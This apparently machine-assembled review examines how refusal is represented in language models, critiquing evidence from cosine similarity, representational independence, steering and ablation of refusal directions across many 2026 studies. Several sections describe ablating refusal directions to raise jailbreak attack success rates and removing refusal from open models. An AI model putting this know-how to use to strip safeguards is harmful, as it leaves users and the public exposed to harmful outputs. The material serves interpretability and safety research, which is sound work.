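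Suppose refusal requires r together with a third signal, w, which the test does not track, and later layers write w only when v is present. Ablating v removes w, so r can no longer cause refusal. The cosine with r may not change, in which case the test would miss r's dependence on v.

The loss for a new direction compares it with each earlier one separately, so a set of directions can come close to passing every pairwise test and still interact when several are ablated together. For example, if the readings along v and w are both 2 and a layer writes the larger of them along r, it still writes 2 after either v or w is ablated, but 0 after both are.

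The definition of representational independence (RepInd) does not include behaviour, so two redundant detectors can pass the test even though their effects on refusal interact. Two directions that no layer writes or reads also pass easily, because their cosines with the activations stay near zero. RDO's other losses make the search unlikely to find such directions, but the RepInd test alone does not exclude them.

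### Whether training can evade the measurement

Because Wollschläger and colleagues used the test as a training loss, the optimiser may have found directions that score well without belonging to separate mechanisms.

A direction can score well simply because the activations barely express it, since the loss penalises absolute changes in cosine. If ablating v halves r's cosine from 0.3 to 0.15, the weighted penalty is 4.5. If it halves a cosine of 0.02, the penalty is only 0.02, although the proportional effect is the same. The suffix experiment counts against this explanation for the first independent direction, since the suffixes could not have greatly reduced its expression if the model hardly expressed it on harmful prompts. Dividing each change by the original cosine would reveal the problem in other directions.

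An optimised direction can also combine two unrelated parts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. One part is causally disconnected, meaning it varies between inputs but does not affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but stays constant on the inputs under study. Patching along the combined direction lets variation in the disconnected part change the dormant part. The paper shows that the strongest misleading directions combine the two in equal amounts.

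Ablating a direction could also produce a jailbreak through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. In a made-up example, the first coordinate of the residual stream is disconnected (it has no effect on the output) and the second is dormant (it can affect the output but ordinarily does not vary). A harmful prompt gives (6, 0), and ablating r = (1, 1)/√2 changes this to (3, −3). If a later layer suppresses refusal when the second coordinate is negative, the model will then comply with the prompt.

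Such a direction could also do well on the independence loss. Before any ablation of r, the direction's cosine with the activation comes entirely from the disconnected coordinate, which v's mechanism may never affect. The suffix experiment does not rule this out, because a suffix could reduce that coordinate while the reward for compliance produced the jailbreak in another way. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers also disagree over whether a dormant pathway explains one earlier case.

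Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that training objectives can exaggerate a direction's effect. They study distributed alignment search, which learns a direction so that copying the activation's component along it from one run to another changes the model's answer. For comparison, they copy the entire activation, which requires no training and transfers only what the network computed. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the component along a single learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the entire activation.

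Copying one part of an activation can have a larger effect on the answer than copying the whole activation, because the remaining parts have the opposite effect. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. An objective that keeps rewarding larger effects favours a part with a large effect, even if other parts would normally counteract it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They tested this change just before the output in 14 models.

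RDO's cross-entropy losses also keep rewarding larger effects, so the ASR of an independent direction could overstate how much the model relies on it. This remains a conjecture for refusal, because Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study refusal directions and copying activations differs from ablating them.

The independent directions' low mutual influence is weak evidence of separate mechanisms because training minimised that quantity, though this does not show that the directions are artefacts. Measurements that training did not target would be more informative, such as how adding one direction affects the cosine with the other, or changes in the last 10 percent of layers. If the directions were also independent by these measures, evasion would be a less plausible explanation.

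### Later uses of the idea

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) adapt the term "representational independence" for a different test, which they call "Cross-Lingual Representational Independence". They study refusal in 18 languages using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. For each language, they measure a direction's margin, which is how far apart it places harmful and harmless prompts. They call two directions independent if their margins have a low correlation across languages.

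Ifebi and colleagues fitted five orthogonal directions to stored activations, starting from a refusal direction computed on English prompts. The first direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages, with average margins of 5.3 in Qwen, 3.8 in Aya and 0.75 in Llama. The other four had margins near or below zero outside English. Correlations among these four were below 0.2 in absolute value, which the researchers interpret as evidence of different circuits.

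Correlations cannot establish that interpretation. Two separate mechanisms could have highly correlated margins just because the model understands the same languages poorly. Conversely, a later layer could connect two directions whose margins are uncorrelated where the researchers measured them. With only 18 languages, a measured correlation of 0.2 is statistically compatible with a true correlation of about 0.6. The study is more useful as a warning that directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in English may not do so in other languages.

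*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) assumes that "functionally independent directions" exist and uses them to explain a result about neurons. Two methods for selecting the neurons most relevant to refusal shared only 3 to 6 percent of their selections, yet editing either selection could make a model refuse. The paper argues that this redundancy would be expected if there were several independent directions. But different sets of neurons could also write to the same direction, so the low overlap does not confirm that the directions are independent.

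*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of methods for removing refusal from open models, cites the finding that orthogonality does not imply independence. It also cites evidence that a single direction is often enough to control refusal, including Joad and colleagues' finding that steering along distinct refusal directions produced nearly identical trade-offs. It concludes that a multi-dimensional representation does not prove that removing refusal requires several directions. A single direction can be enough even when the mechanisms are separate, because if a model refuses only when two mechanisms are both active, ablating either one will stop refusal.

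## Cosine similarity as evidence about two refusal directions

Cosine similarity is easier to compute than representational independence, and researchers often treat a low value as a sign of separate mechanisms. This inference assumes that a low cosine similarity means the model has two different refusal directions, and that different directions work through different mechanisms. The first assumption can fail because unrelated or badly estimated vectors also have low cosine similarity. The second can fail because later layers can respond similarly to vectors that point in different directions.

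### What chance produces

Two random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. If we choose coordinates so that one vector lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

The residual streams of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.017 in magnitude. About 95 percent of random pairs fall between −0.033 and 0.033. Two unrelated vectors will therefore usually have a cosine near zero, including when one of them has nothing to do with refusal.

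In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) trained rotations of the activations that increase or reduce refusal, without using a refusal direction. In a DeepSeek model with 3,584 dimensions, the rotations moved activations far from the difference-in-means refusal direction. Bunin and colleagues do not conclude from this that a single direction is insufficient, because two directions chosen without reference to each other are "close to orthogonal by default". They propose constraining the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring how much control over refusal it loses.

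Comparing a small cosine with the chance value can also show that it is too large to dismiss. Zhong and Li call their persona and refusal directions approximately orthogonal, yet the cosines between them are, in absolute value, roughly 12 times the typical chance value in Llama and 17 times in Qwen. Cosines with a random vector stayed below 0.05. In their appendix, Zhong and Li describe the same two directions as "anti-correlated".

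However, random vectors are a lenient baseline because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Even meaningless differences between groups of prompts therefore tend to fall along the same few directions. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, two such differences would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, rather than 0.017.

### What noise does to a cosine

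A difference-in-means direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Suppose two researchers estimate the same true vector s from different prompts and get s + e₁ and s + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors of equal length. In high dimensions, the errors are nearly orthogonal to s and to each other. The inner product of the two estimates is then about |s|², while each has a squared length of about |s|² + |e|². Their cosine is therefore about

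|s|² / (|s|² + |e|²)

| Length of the error relative to the true vector | Cosine between two estimates of one direction |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

If the error in each estimate is as long as the true vector, two estimates of the same direction are 60 degrees apart. A researcher who did not know about the noise could mistake them for two different directions.

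A split-half check measures this noise by dividing the prompts for one category into two halves, computing a direction from each, and taking the cosine between them. If the split-half cosines for two categories are r₁ and r₂, and the true directions have cosine c, the expected cosine between estimates from samples the size of those halves is about c√(r₁r₂). Two directions with a true cosine of 0.8 and split-half cosines of 0.5 would have an estimated cosine of about 0.4.

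Comparing separate estimates of the same direction can change what the cosine between two different directions suggests. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built directions for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Across estimates from different speakers, the cosine was 0.65 between two anger directions and 0.60 between anger and surprise. The 0.60 alone would suggest two related but distinct directions, but because the anger estimates matched each other only slightly better, anger and surprise seem to share almost the same direction.

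Deriving two directions from shared material can also raise their cosine similarity. About a third of the apparent similarity between Kuli's emotion directions disappeared when the directions came from different speakers.

Joad and colleagues estimated each of their 11 refusal directions from only 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, so the estimates could have been noisy. To check this in Gemma 2 9B, they repeatedly drew new sets of the same size from each category and re-estimated the directions. The average cosine between directions from the same category was between 0.96 and 0.99. Some categories were too small to draw from without overlap, which inflates the cosine. For example, any two draws of 32 from the 47 usable hate-speech prompts share at least 17. But the crimes category had 128 usable prompts and still reached 0.99.

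They also computed a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered benign ones. Directions computed from 100 small samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the difference between their categories.

Split-half checks within one dataset cannot show whether a direction depends on that dataset. Joad and colleagues repeated the contrast between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. The cosine with directions from the training data was only 0.70.

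The effect was larger for benign prompts that the model wrongly refuses. The direction for these mistaken refusals in the training data had a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction for harmful requests, while one built from 23 XSTest prompts had a cosine of 0.53. The XSTest direction had a cosine of only 0.15 with the mistaken-refusal directions from the training data. The low value of 0.10, which on its own would suggest that mistaken refusals and harmful requests have different directions, may therefore reflect the dataset as much as how the model handles mistaken refusals.

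### Eleven directions with different angles

Seven of Joad and colleagues' 11 categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person.

Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine between these directions as 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to orthogonal. They give exact figures for Gemma, where 18 of the 55 pairs lie in that range, 26 lie above it and 11 below. The cosines range from −0.062, between incomplete requests and the XSTest direction, to 0.917, between hate speech and crime. All but the highest few are well below the within-category values, so the directions differ by more than sampling noise.

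Mid-range cosines are hard to interpret because most of the directions are computed by subtracting an average over benign prompts from the same pool. Subtracting a shared average can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5, as it can for two language contrasts that both use English as the baseline. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for either shared or separate refusal components.

The XSTest direction uses XSTest's own benign prompts. Its cosine is −0.062 with the direction for incomplete requests and 0.099 with the one for unsupported requests. These are the only two pairs with an absolute cosine below 0.1. The different benign set could partly explain why these values are closer to zero than the rest.

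Differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation. Joad and colleagues labelled the topic of every prompt and found that each category covered many topics. They also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to change the reason for refusing while keeping the topic the same. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the direction rebuilt from them, refusals citing such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting non-safety prompts as safety prompts had smaller effects, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewritings had no measurable effect. The directions seem to depend partly on the reason for refusal, at least in Gemma.

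### The same directions under steering

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of three models. The test set had 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each model refused 50 percent of each kind without steering.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts across the 11 directions | Refusal of benign prompts across the 11 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
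| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

Most directions, whatever the angles between them, made the models refuse nearly everything. The direction for incomplete requests was the exception, with the weakest effect in Llama and almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rates.

The wording of the refusals changed more. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about the model's own limits in all 25 test cases. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear. The safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

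One objection is that directions with quite different effects will look the same when nearly every refusal rate is close to 100 percent. The results for Gemma at lower strengths allow a partial check.

| Steering strength | Safety directions: refusal of harmful / benign prompts | Other four directions: refusal of harmful / benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% / 21–29% | 89–95% / 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% / 56–82% | 91–96% / 38–40% |
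| 60 | 99–100% / 96–100% | 94–100% / 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% / 98–100% | 98–100% / 88–97% |

The objection is correct when the directions are compared at equal strengths. At strength 30, the safety directions cause many more refusals of benign requests than the other four do. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is "the high-strength limit of a family of curves".

But the directions may still give similar refusal rates on harmful prompts when their refusal rates on benign prompts are equal. At strength 30, the crime direction gives refusal rates of 98 percent on harmful prompts and 66 percent on benign ones. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person gives 100 percent and 66 percent. This is consistent with the directions acting on a single shared mechanism, with some needing less strength than others to produce the same effect.

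This check is limited because refusal of harmful prompts is already near 90 percent or higher at the weakest setting, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Benign refusals at that setting are also about half the stated unsteered rate of 50 percent. Adding a refusal direction should not reduce refusals, so these figures may have a different baseline. In Llama, refusal rates under weak steering were well below the ceiling for every direction, at 46 to 60 percent on harmful prompts and 30 to 34 percent on benign ones. The directions look similar there too, but they barely changed the model's behaviour, and 100 prompts of each kind are too few to detect small differences.

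The steering results show only that two directions separated by a large angle can have nearly the same effect on whether the model refuses. They do not establish a single mechanism, because two separate mechanisms that both produce refusal would also give similar refusal rates.

### Shared features behind the directions

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. For each refusal category, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten latents reproduced the steering results in Gemma and Llama, while random latents had much weaker effects.

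When each category's refusal direction was rebuilt from its top-ranked latents, the average cosine between the rebuilt and original directions was between 0.85 and 0.97. This shows that the latents capture each direction well, but not that the categories share latents, since 11 separate sets of latents could reproduce the directions equally well.

The overlap between the sets is more relevant. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues interpret these as a common core, with a smaller group of latents for particular styles and topics. This count could overstate the overlap. A latent that is never active on either group of prompts scores zero, so if fewer than 1,000 latents score above zero, latents tied at zero fill the rest of each list. Breaking the ties in a fixed order would then put many of the same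 inactive latents in every list.

If the core is real, it explains how directions can have low cosines and still share components. Two categories can use the same latents in different proportions. For example, 2a + b and a − 2b are orthogonal when a and b are orthogonal and have equal length.

### The same directions under ablation

Joad and colleagues got a different result when they ablated each direction and measured how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing, using a pool that covered all 11 categories. They also tried directions built from other selections of prompts.

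| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11) | 1–92% | 14–40% | 0–14% |
| Equal numbers from all categories (average of 5 draws) | 35% | 38% | 46% |
| Short, clearly refused questions from all categories (average of 5 draws) | 51% | 66% | 79% |
| 32 selected harmful prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset | 87% | 61% | 76% |

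Most single-category directions transferred poorly, though some worked broadly. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared refusal core that no single category captures well. Their summary reports 87, 70 and 81 percent for a direction sampled equally from all categories. In the detailed results, those figures are for the WildGuardMix selection in Qwen and the best draw of short questions in Llama and Gemma, and equal sampling did much worse.

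Prompts from a single dataset did as well or better, so mixing categories is not the whole explanation. The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. In Qwen, five draws with the same equal-sampling method gave results from 17 to 64 percent.

Poor transfer is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because many of the directions failed on their own kind of prompt. In Gemma, ablating the general safety direction stopped only 2.5 percent of refusals on safety and content-policy prompts. If ablating a direction does not stop refusals in its own category, the test cannot show whether another category uses the same mechanism. A separate test by Joad and colleagues found that ablation can reveal differences between categories when it works on some of them.

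Steering with any of the 11 directions seems to have much the same effect on refusal, but most of them look dispensable when ablated. These results are compatible if adding any of several signals can trigger refusal and the model has backups when one is missing. The cosine similarities between the directions would not have been enough to predict either result.

### Whether cosine predicts the effects of steering

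Individual cases could be misleading, so it helps to check how well cosines predict effects across many pairs of directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours were refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, acceptance of correction, self-preservation, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems.

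For each ordered pair, Raj steered along the direction for one behaviour and measured the change in the other behaviour, using questions with two possible answers. Testing 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. The added vector's length was always 20 percent of the average length of the residual stream at that layer.

The signed cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect. None of the 5,040 possible relabellings of the seven behaviours gave a stronger correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation between the absolute values of the cosine and the effect was only 0.04, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.60).

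A cosine therefore gave some information about whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another, but almost none about how much. An argument from near-orthogonality depends on the size of the effect, because it assumes that directions with cosines close to zero have little effect on each other. However, the measured effects were small, with an average change in the probability of an answer of about 0.036 even at the most responsive depth, and measurement noise would weaken any correlation.

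Raj compared directions for different behaviours, not several directions for refusal. Refusal directions all affect the same output, so cosine similarity could be a better or worse guide for them.

A larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five other similarity measures explained up to 23 percent. Whitening the vectors helped only in some models.

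Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture differences in how two directions affect each other. Among pairs in which each direction significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

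Ong and colleagues also tested the common safety check of computing a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction before using the vector. The cosine did not correlate positively with the vector's measured effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* did find a relationship, but it measured jailbreak success in other models, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on mostly ordinary requests. Neither result supports treating a low cosine as proof that a vector does not affect refusal.

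Their alternative method estimated how a change at one layer carries through to a later one, using only text from the unsteered model. It predicted the correct sign for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it flagged as large. This suggests that much of what cosine similarity misses comes from the processing between layers.

### A low cosine that matched a weak effect

A low cosine sometimes does coincide with a weak effect. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, computed refusal directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik prompts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At layer 30, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01, within the range expected by chance. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English refusals.

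| Direction ablated | Compliance with harmful requests in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

Refusal in Bashkir can use the English direction, even though that direction is nearly orthogonal to the one computed from Bashkir prompts. Adding the English direction reduced compliance in Bashkir from 88 to 41 percent. Ablating the Bashkir direction also reduced compliance, from 88 to 72 percent, instead of increasing it. The model seldom refuses in Bashkir and barely separates harmful from harmless Bashkir prompts at this layer, so the Bashkir direction may be mostly noise. Its low cosine similarity to the English direction is therefore not good evidence that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism.

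The Tajik direction was also nearly orthogonal to the English one, but ablating it raised compliance in English from 5 to 33 percent, a substantial effect compared with the negligible one in the other case.

Cosine similarity also depends on the layer. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova suggests that the model represents refusal in these languages at a different depth. Ablating a Bashkir direction taken from the later layers would test this.

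### Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals

High cosines can also be misleading. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals caused by safety rules. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal, each matched with a similar prompt that the model should answer. Each direction therefore had its own matched controls, which avoids the shared benign pool that complicates the results of Joad and colleagues.

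They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Choosing this layer favours a high value, but the directions clearly overlap.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. This adds no information beyond the cosine, because for two unit vectors with cosine c, that component is always √((1 + c)/2). It is 0.71 even for orthogonal vectors.

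In their next test, they trained a probe to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and applied it to the other kind, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals. A single cosine of 0.7 or 0.8 does not reveal this asymmetry. Its cause is less clear, because a probe's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as its direction, and a threshold that suits one kind of refusal may be wrong for the other.

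The two kinds of refusal also diverged in the last few layers, where knowledge refusals moved towards words about availability and uncertainty, and safety refusals towards words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In support, adding either direction generally made models refuse more prompts they would otherwise answer, though the effect varied widely between models. If they are right, a cosine from a middle layer would mostly reflect what the two kinds share, and one from a late layer would also reflect how they differ.

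### What to report with a cosine

A cosine between two refusal directions is easier to interpret alongside four other pieces of information.

- A chance baseline. The minimum is 1/√d for the model's number of dimensions. A stricter baseline swaps the harmful and harmless labels at random, recomputes both directions and takes their cosine, which allows for the uneven spread of activations. Raj used label-shuffled directions of this kind as controls for steering.

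- The split-half cosine of each direction, from halves that share neither harmful nor benign prompts. A repeat on a second dataset would show whether the direction depends on the source of the prompts.

- The layer and token position of each direction. Joad and colleagues used different layers and tokens for steering and ablation in Llama, so even one category can have more than one direction. Cosines at every layer are more informative than a single value from the layer with the best result.

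- An intervention. Each direction should first change refusal on its own prompts, because otherwise a failure to affect the other category means little. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) combines geometry and intervention in this way. It compares steering directions for how models describe their attitude to risk with directions for the risks they actually take. Directions of the same kind were more similar than directions of different kinds, and a permutation test supported the difference. Removing the other kind's directions preserved 97 and 92 percent of the effect on behaviour for two groups of directions. Direct overlap therefore contributed little to these effects, although later layers could still connect the two kinds.

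## What it takes to show two separate refusal mechanisms

Neither low cosine similarity nor representational independence (RepInd) shows that two refusal directions belong to separate mechanisms. Showing this is hard partly because researchers mean different things by "separate mechanism".

Some researchers call two refusal mechanisms "separate" when different inputs trigger them. For example, a model might refuse one request because it is harmful and another because it asks for the model's hidden instructions. Others use the word when different parts of the network, such as different attention heads or MLPs, compute them. "Separate" can also mean behaviourally independent, so that neither direction's effect on refusal depends on the other.

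Two refusal mechanisms can be separate in one sense but not in another. For example, two detectors may respond to different requests but feed the same late layer, which then produces the refusal. Two groups of components may also have no members in common but respond to the same requests, so removing either group may have little visible effect because the other can still cause the refusal.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, use "mechanism" to mean components. They trained three base models to refuse, using imitation of example answers, imitation of answers with written reasoning, and preference optimisation, which rewards a preferred answer over a rejected one. To find the components that mattered for refusal, they copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation,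 and one MLP dominated after training on reasoning. After preference optimisation, the effect was spread over many MLPs. Similar behaviour can therefore depend on different components, at least in separately trained models.

In two of the Gemma-2-9B versions, every component tested had a similar effect. This was interpreted as redundancy, but it would also happen if each component supplied part of a required total. Disabling several components at once would distinguish the two explanations.

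### Ablating neither, either and both

The four refusal rates that test behavioural independence, with neither direction ablated, either one, or both, form a two-by-two design. The interaction is

(fall from ablating r when v is already ablated) − (fall from ablating r when v is intact)

| Case | Neither ablated | r ablated | v ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
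| Either signal is enough for refusal | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Refusal needs both signals | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −80 points |

Both kinds of interaction can occur between signals that never influence each other. Suppose the stream contains 2 units along r and 2 along an orthogonal v, and no layer reads one direction and writes to the other. A late component adds the two readings and triggers refusal if the sum exceeds a threshold. Ablating r leaves the reading along v at 2, apart from small changes due to rescaling, so the directions are representationally independent.

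The effect of ablation depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1, either signal is enough, so ablating one leaves refusal intact and ablating both removes it. If the threshold is 3, refusal needs both signals, so ablating either removes it. Two signals can therefore be represented independently without affecting refusal independently.

The same component can also produce different interactions on different prompts. With a threshold of 3, the model still refuses a prompt that contains 4 units of each signal after one signal is ablated, but it stops refusing a prompt that contains 2 units of each. If half the prompts are of each kind, the refusal rate is 100 percent with no ablation, 50 percent with either signal ablated, and 0 percent with both ablated. The average interaction is zero, although the two signals interact on every prompt. Researchers should record which prompts change under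 each ablation as well as the overall rates.

A chain, in which r causes v and v causes refusal, gives the same ablation results as two unconnected signals that are both needed. Measuring v while r is ablated separates these cases. So does adding one direction to harmless prompts while ablating the other at every layer. In idealised form, the predictions are:

| Structure | Does ablating r weaken v? | Add r, ablate v | Add v, ablate r |
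|---|---|---|---|
| r causes v, and v causes refusal | Yes | No refusal | Refusal |
| Refusal needs both signals | No | No refusal | No refusal |
| Either signal is enough | No | Refusal | Refusal |

### Probabilities and log-odds

Whether two effects add up also depends on the scale. The log-odds of refusal are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusal. Suppose the log-odds start at 4 and each ablation lowers them by 3.

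| Ablated | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.98 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both | −2 | 0.12 |

The effects are exactly additive in log-odds. In probability, the first ablation lowers refusal by 25 percentage points and the second by 61, so a researcher who looked only at percentages might report a backup mechanism. Effects can also be additive in percentage points but not in log-odds. Suppose the refusal rate is 90 percent with both directions intact, 60 percent with r ablated, 50 percent with v ablated, and 20 percent with both ablated. Ablating r lowers refusal by 30 points whether or not v is intact, but it lowers the log-odds by 1.79 when v is intact and by 1.39 when it is not.

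The distortion is worst when a model refuses almost everything. If the log-odds of refusal start at 8 and each ablation lowers them by 5, the refusal rate is about 100 percent with no ablation, 95 percent with either direction ablated, and 12 percent with both ablated. These rates look almost the same as those of a model in which either signal alone is enough to cause refusal.

Percentages measure how many requests the model refuses, which is often what matters in practice, while log-odds suit mechanisms that add separate amounts to the score for refusing, so neither scale is always correct. If ablating r has exactly no effect while v is intact but lowers refusal once v is gone, the two interact on both scales. When refusal is near 100 percent, though, it is hard to tell no effect from one that barely changes the percentage. Measuring the probability of typical refusal openings helps because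 that probability can fall while the model still refuses, but this method misses refusals that begin in other ways.

### Joint ablation of independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their representationally independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with each added direction, though the gains were smaller after the fourth. With four directions, the ASR exceeded that from ablating the difference-in-means (DIM) direction. Ablating several DIM directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than "different manifestations of a single mechanism".

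The rise shows that the first independent direction does not capture everything the later ones do. It does not show that the effects are additive, although the paper describes them that way. Testing additivity would require comparing each joint effect with the sum of the separate effects on a stated scale.

The result could also come from removing one mechanism more completely. Suppose a single component reads the stream along

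u = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 2

where the four directions are orthogonal unit vectors. If the stream contains 5 units along each, the reading is 10, and every ablation lowers it by 2.5. More prompts would stop triggering refusal with each ablation, although only one component is involved. The directions could also pass the independence test approximately. If the stream contains another 30 units of unrelated content, ablating r₁ changes the cosine with r₂ only from 0.158 to 0.160.

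This explanation works only if the search is imperfect or the mechanism reads along several vectors. Otherwise, the search would find u itself and leave nothing for later directions to remove. Both conditions are plausible, because results varied between training runs and an MLP contains many neurons with their own reading vectors. The independence test also rules out some versions of the single-mechanism explanation, such as one where a later layer amplifies the whole signal, because the directions would then fail the test.

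The DIM comparison does not settle whether the rise in ASR depends on independence. DIM directions from different layers come from the same contrast between prompts, so they may largely repeat one another. They also lack the optimisation that made the independent directions effective. A closer control would ablate the same number of orthogonal refusal directions, optimised in the same way but without the independence requirement. If this raised ASR as much, the rise would not depend on independence. All the independent directions also share the same training targets, which favours directions that produce the same effect in different ways.

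Another experiment suggests that different directions work on different prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a four-dimensional refusal cone in Gemma 2 2B and scored each prompt by its most successful ablation. With few samples, this gave a higher attack success rate than ablating one direction and repeatedly sampling answers. With many samples, random variation in the answers mattered more. The advantage with few samples is evidence that the directions complement each other, but two directions could also succeed on different prompts by disturbing the same mechanism in different ways.

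### A two-by-two comparison with random controls

The most complete two-by-two comparison comes from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which is about removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) while trying to keep refusal intact. Kim et al. computed a refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered harmful prompts. They then paired refused responses with answered ones and extracted three more directions along which the differences between pairs varied most. All four directions are orthogonal.

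They ablated these directions at one middle layer on 128 harmful prompts that each model had refused during prompt selection. For comparison, they removed vectors of the same size from the activations along random directions, three times for each condition.

| Directions ablated | Refusal rate, Gemma-3-4B | Random controls | Refusal rate, Qwen3-4B | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | | 96.1% | |
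| Refusal direction | 48.4% | 73–92% | 69.5% | 83–87% |
| Three further directions | 26.6% | 64–74% | 59.4% | 74–84% |
| All four | 18.0% | 56–81% | 43.8% | 73–81% |

The three further directions clearly affect refusal, since ablating them lowered it much more than the controls did. The backdoor removal results also support this. In Gemma, an edit that protected only the main refusal direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 11.6 percentage points, while edits that protected all four directions raised it by 5.8 to 7.1 points.

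It is less clear whether the main direction acts independently of the other three. In Gemma, ablating it lowered refusal by 47 points when the others were intact and by 9 when they were also ablated. In Qwen, the falls were 27 and 16 points. Gemma's second fall had to be smaller because the separate effects add up to 116 points, more than the model's whole refusal rate. But the effect also shrinks in log-odds, from 3.1 to 0.5 in Gemma and from 2.4 to 0.6 in Qwen.

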